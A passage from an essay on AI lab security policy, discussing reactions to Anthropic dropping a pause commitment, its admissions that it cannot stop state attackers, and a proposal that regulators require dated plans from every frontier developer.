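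These critics were angry mainly because Anthropic had dropped an apparent commitment to pause, which many of them thought it had presented as binding. Its admission that it couldn't stop states mattered less to them. Karnofsky replied that such policies had always allowed for exceptions, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it had given. Much of the criticism was therefore about the earlier overstatement. A company that had said in 2023 that it might never be able to protect its weights from a state would have had less to retract.

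Some critics also reward candor, though often only after reading closely. Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of the Risk Reports but later wrote that he had been wrong. He called himself "a big fan" of the August report because Anthropic had volunteered several embarrassing failures, though in the same review he called its exclusion of nation-states "No good". GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative" but became more favorable on a closer look. This is only limited comfort to a company, since most people will see just the headline.

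Vagueness also protects a lab less than it might seem to. The Financial Times report named both OpenAI and Anthropic and gave them the same poor rating, although only one had admitted the problem. Once outsiders can estimate a lab's security, a vague promise mostly keeps the lab from being able to say it had been honest about it.

Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude from Anthropic's new policy that safety recommendations are empty talk, since the companies don't plan to follow them unilaterally, or that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation. He considered both conclusions mostly true and wrote that "We can't leave this up to the companies" was true as well. A commenter wished he hadn't buried such an important sentence two-thirds of the way into a long post, and Anthropic's admissions about state attackers are similarly buried.

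Rules can also penalize honest assessments. Anthropic's old policy tied a possible pause to its capability thresholds, and Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its protections were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he expects honesty to be easier now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer has such severe consequences.

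Removing every consequence also has a drawback. Anthropic reported in February and again in August that it couldn't stop the most capable state attackers, and neither admission required it to do anything by a particular date. If that continues, readers may come to treat the admission as boilerplate. A milder rule could avoid both problems. Regulators could require every frontier developer to name the attackers it can't stop and publish a dated plan for shortening that list. Because the rule would apply to every developer, honesty would no longer put one company at a disadvantage. A lab that missed a date would have to explain why, but it would not have to shut down its research because it had admitted a weakness.
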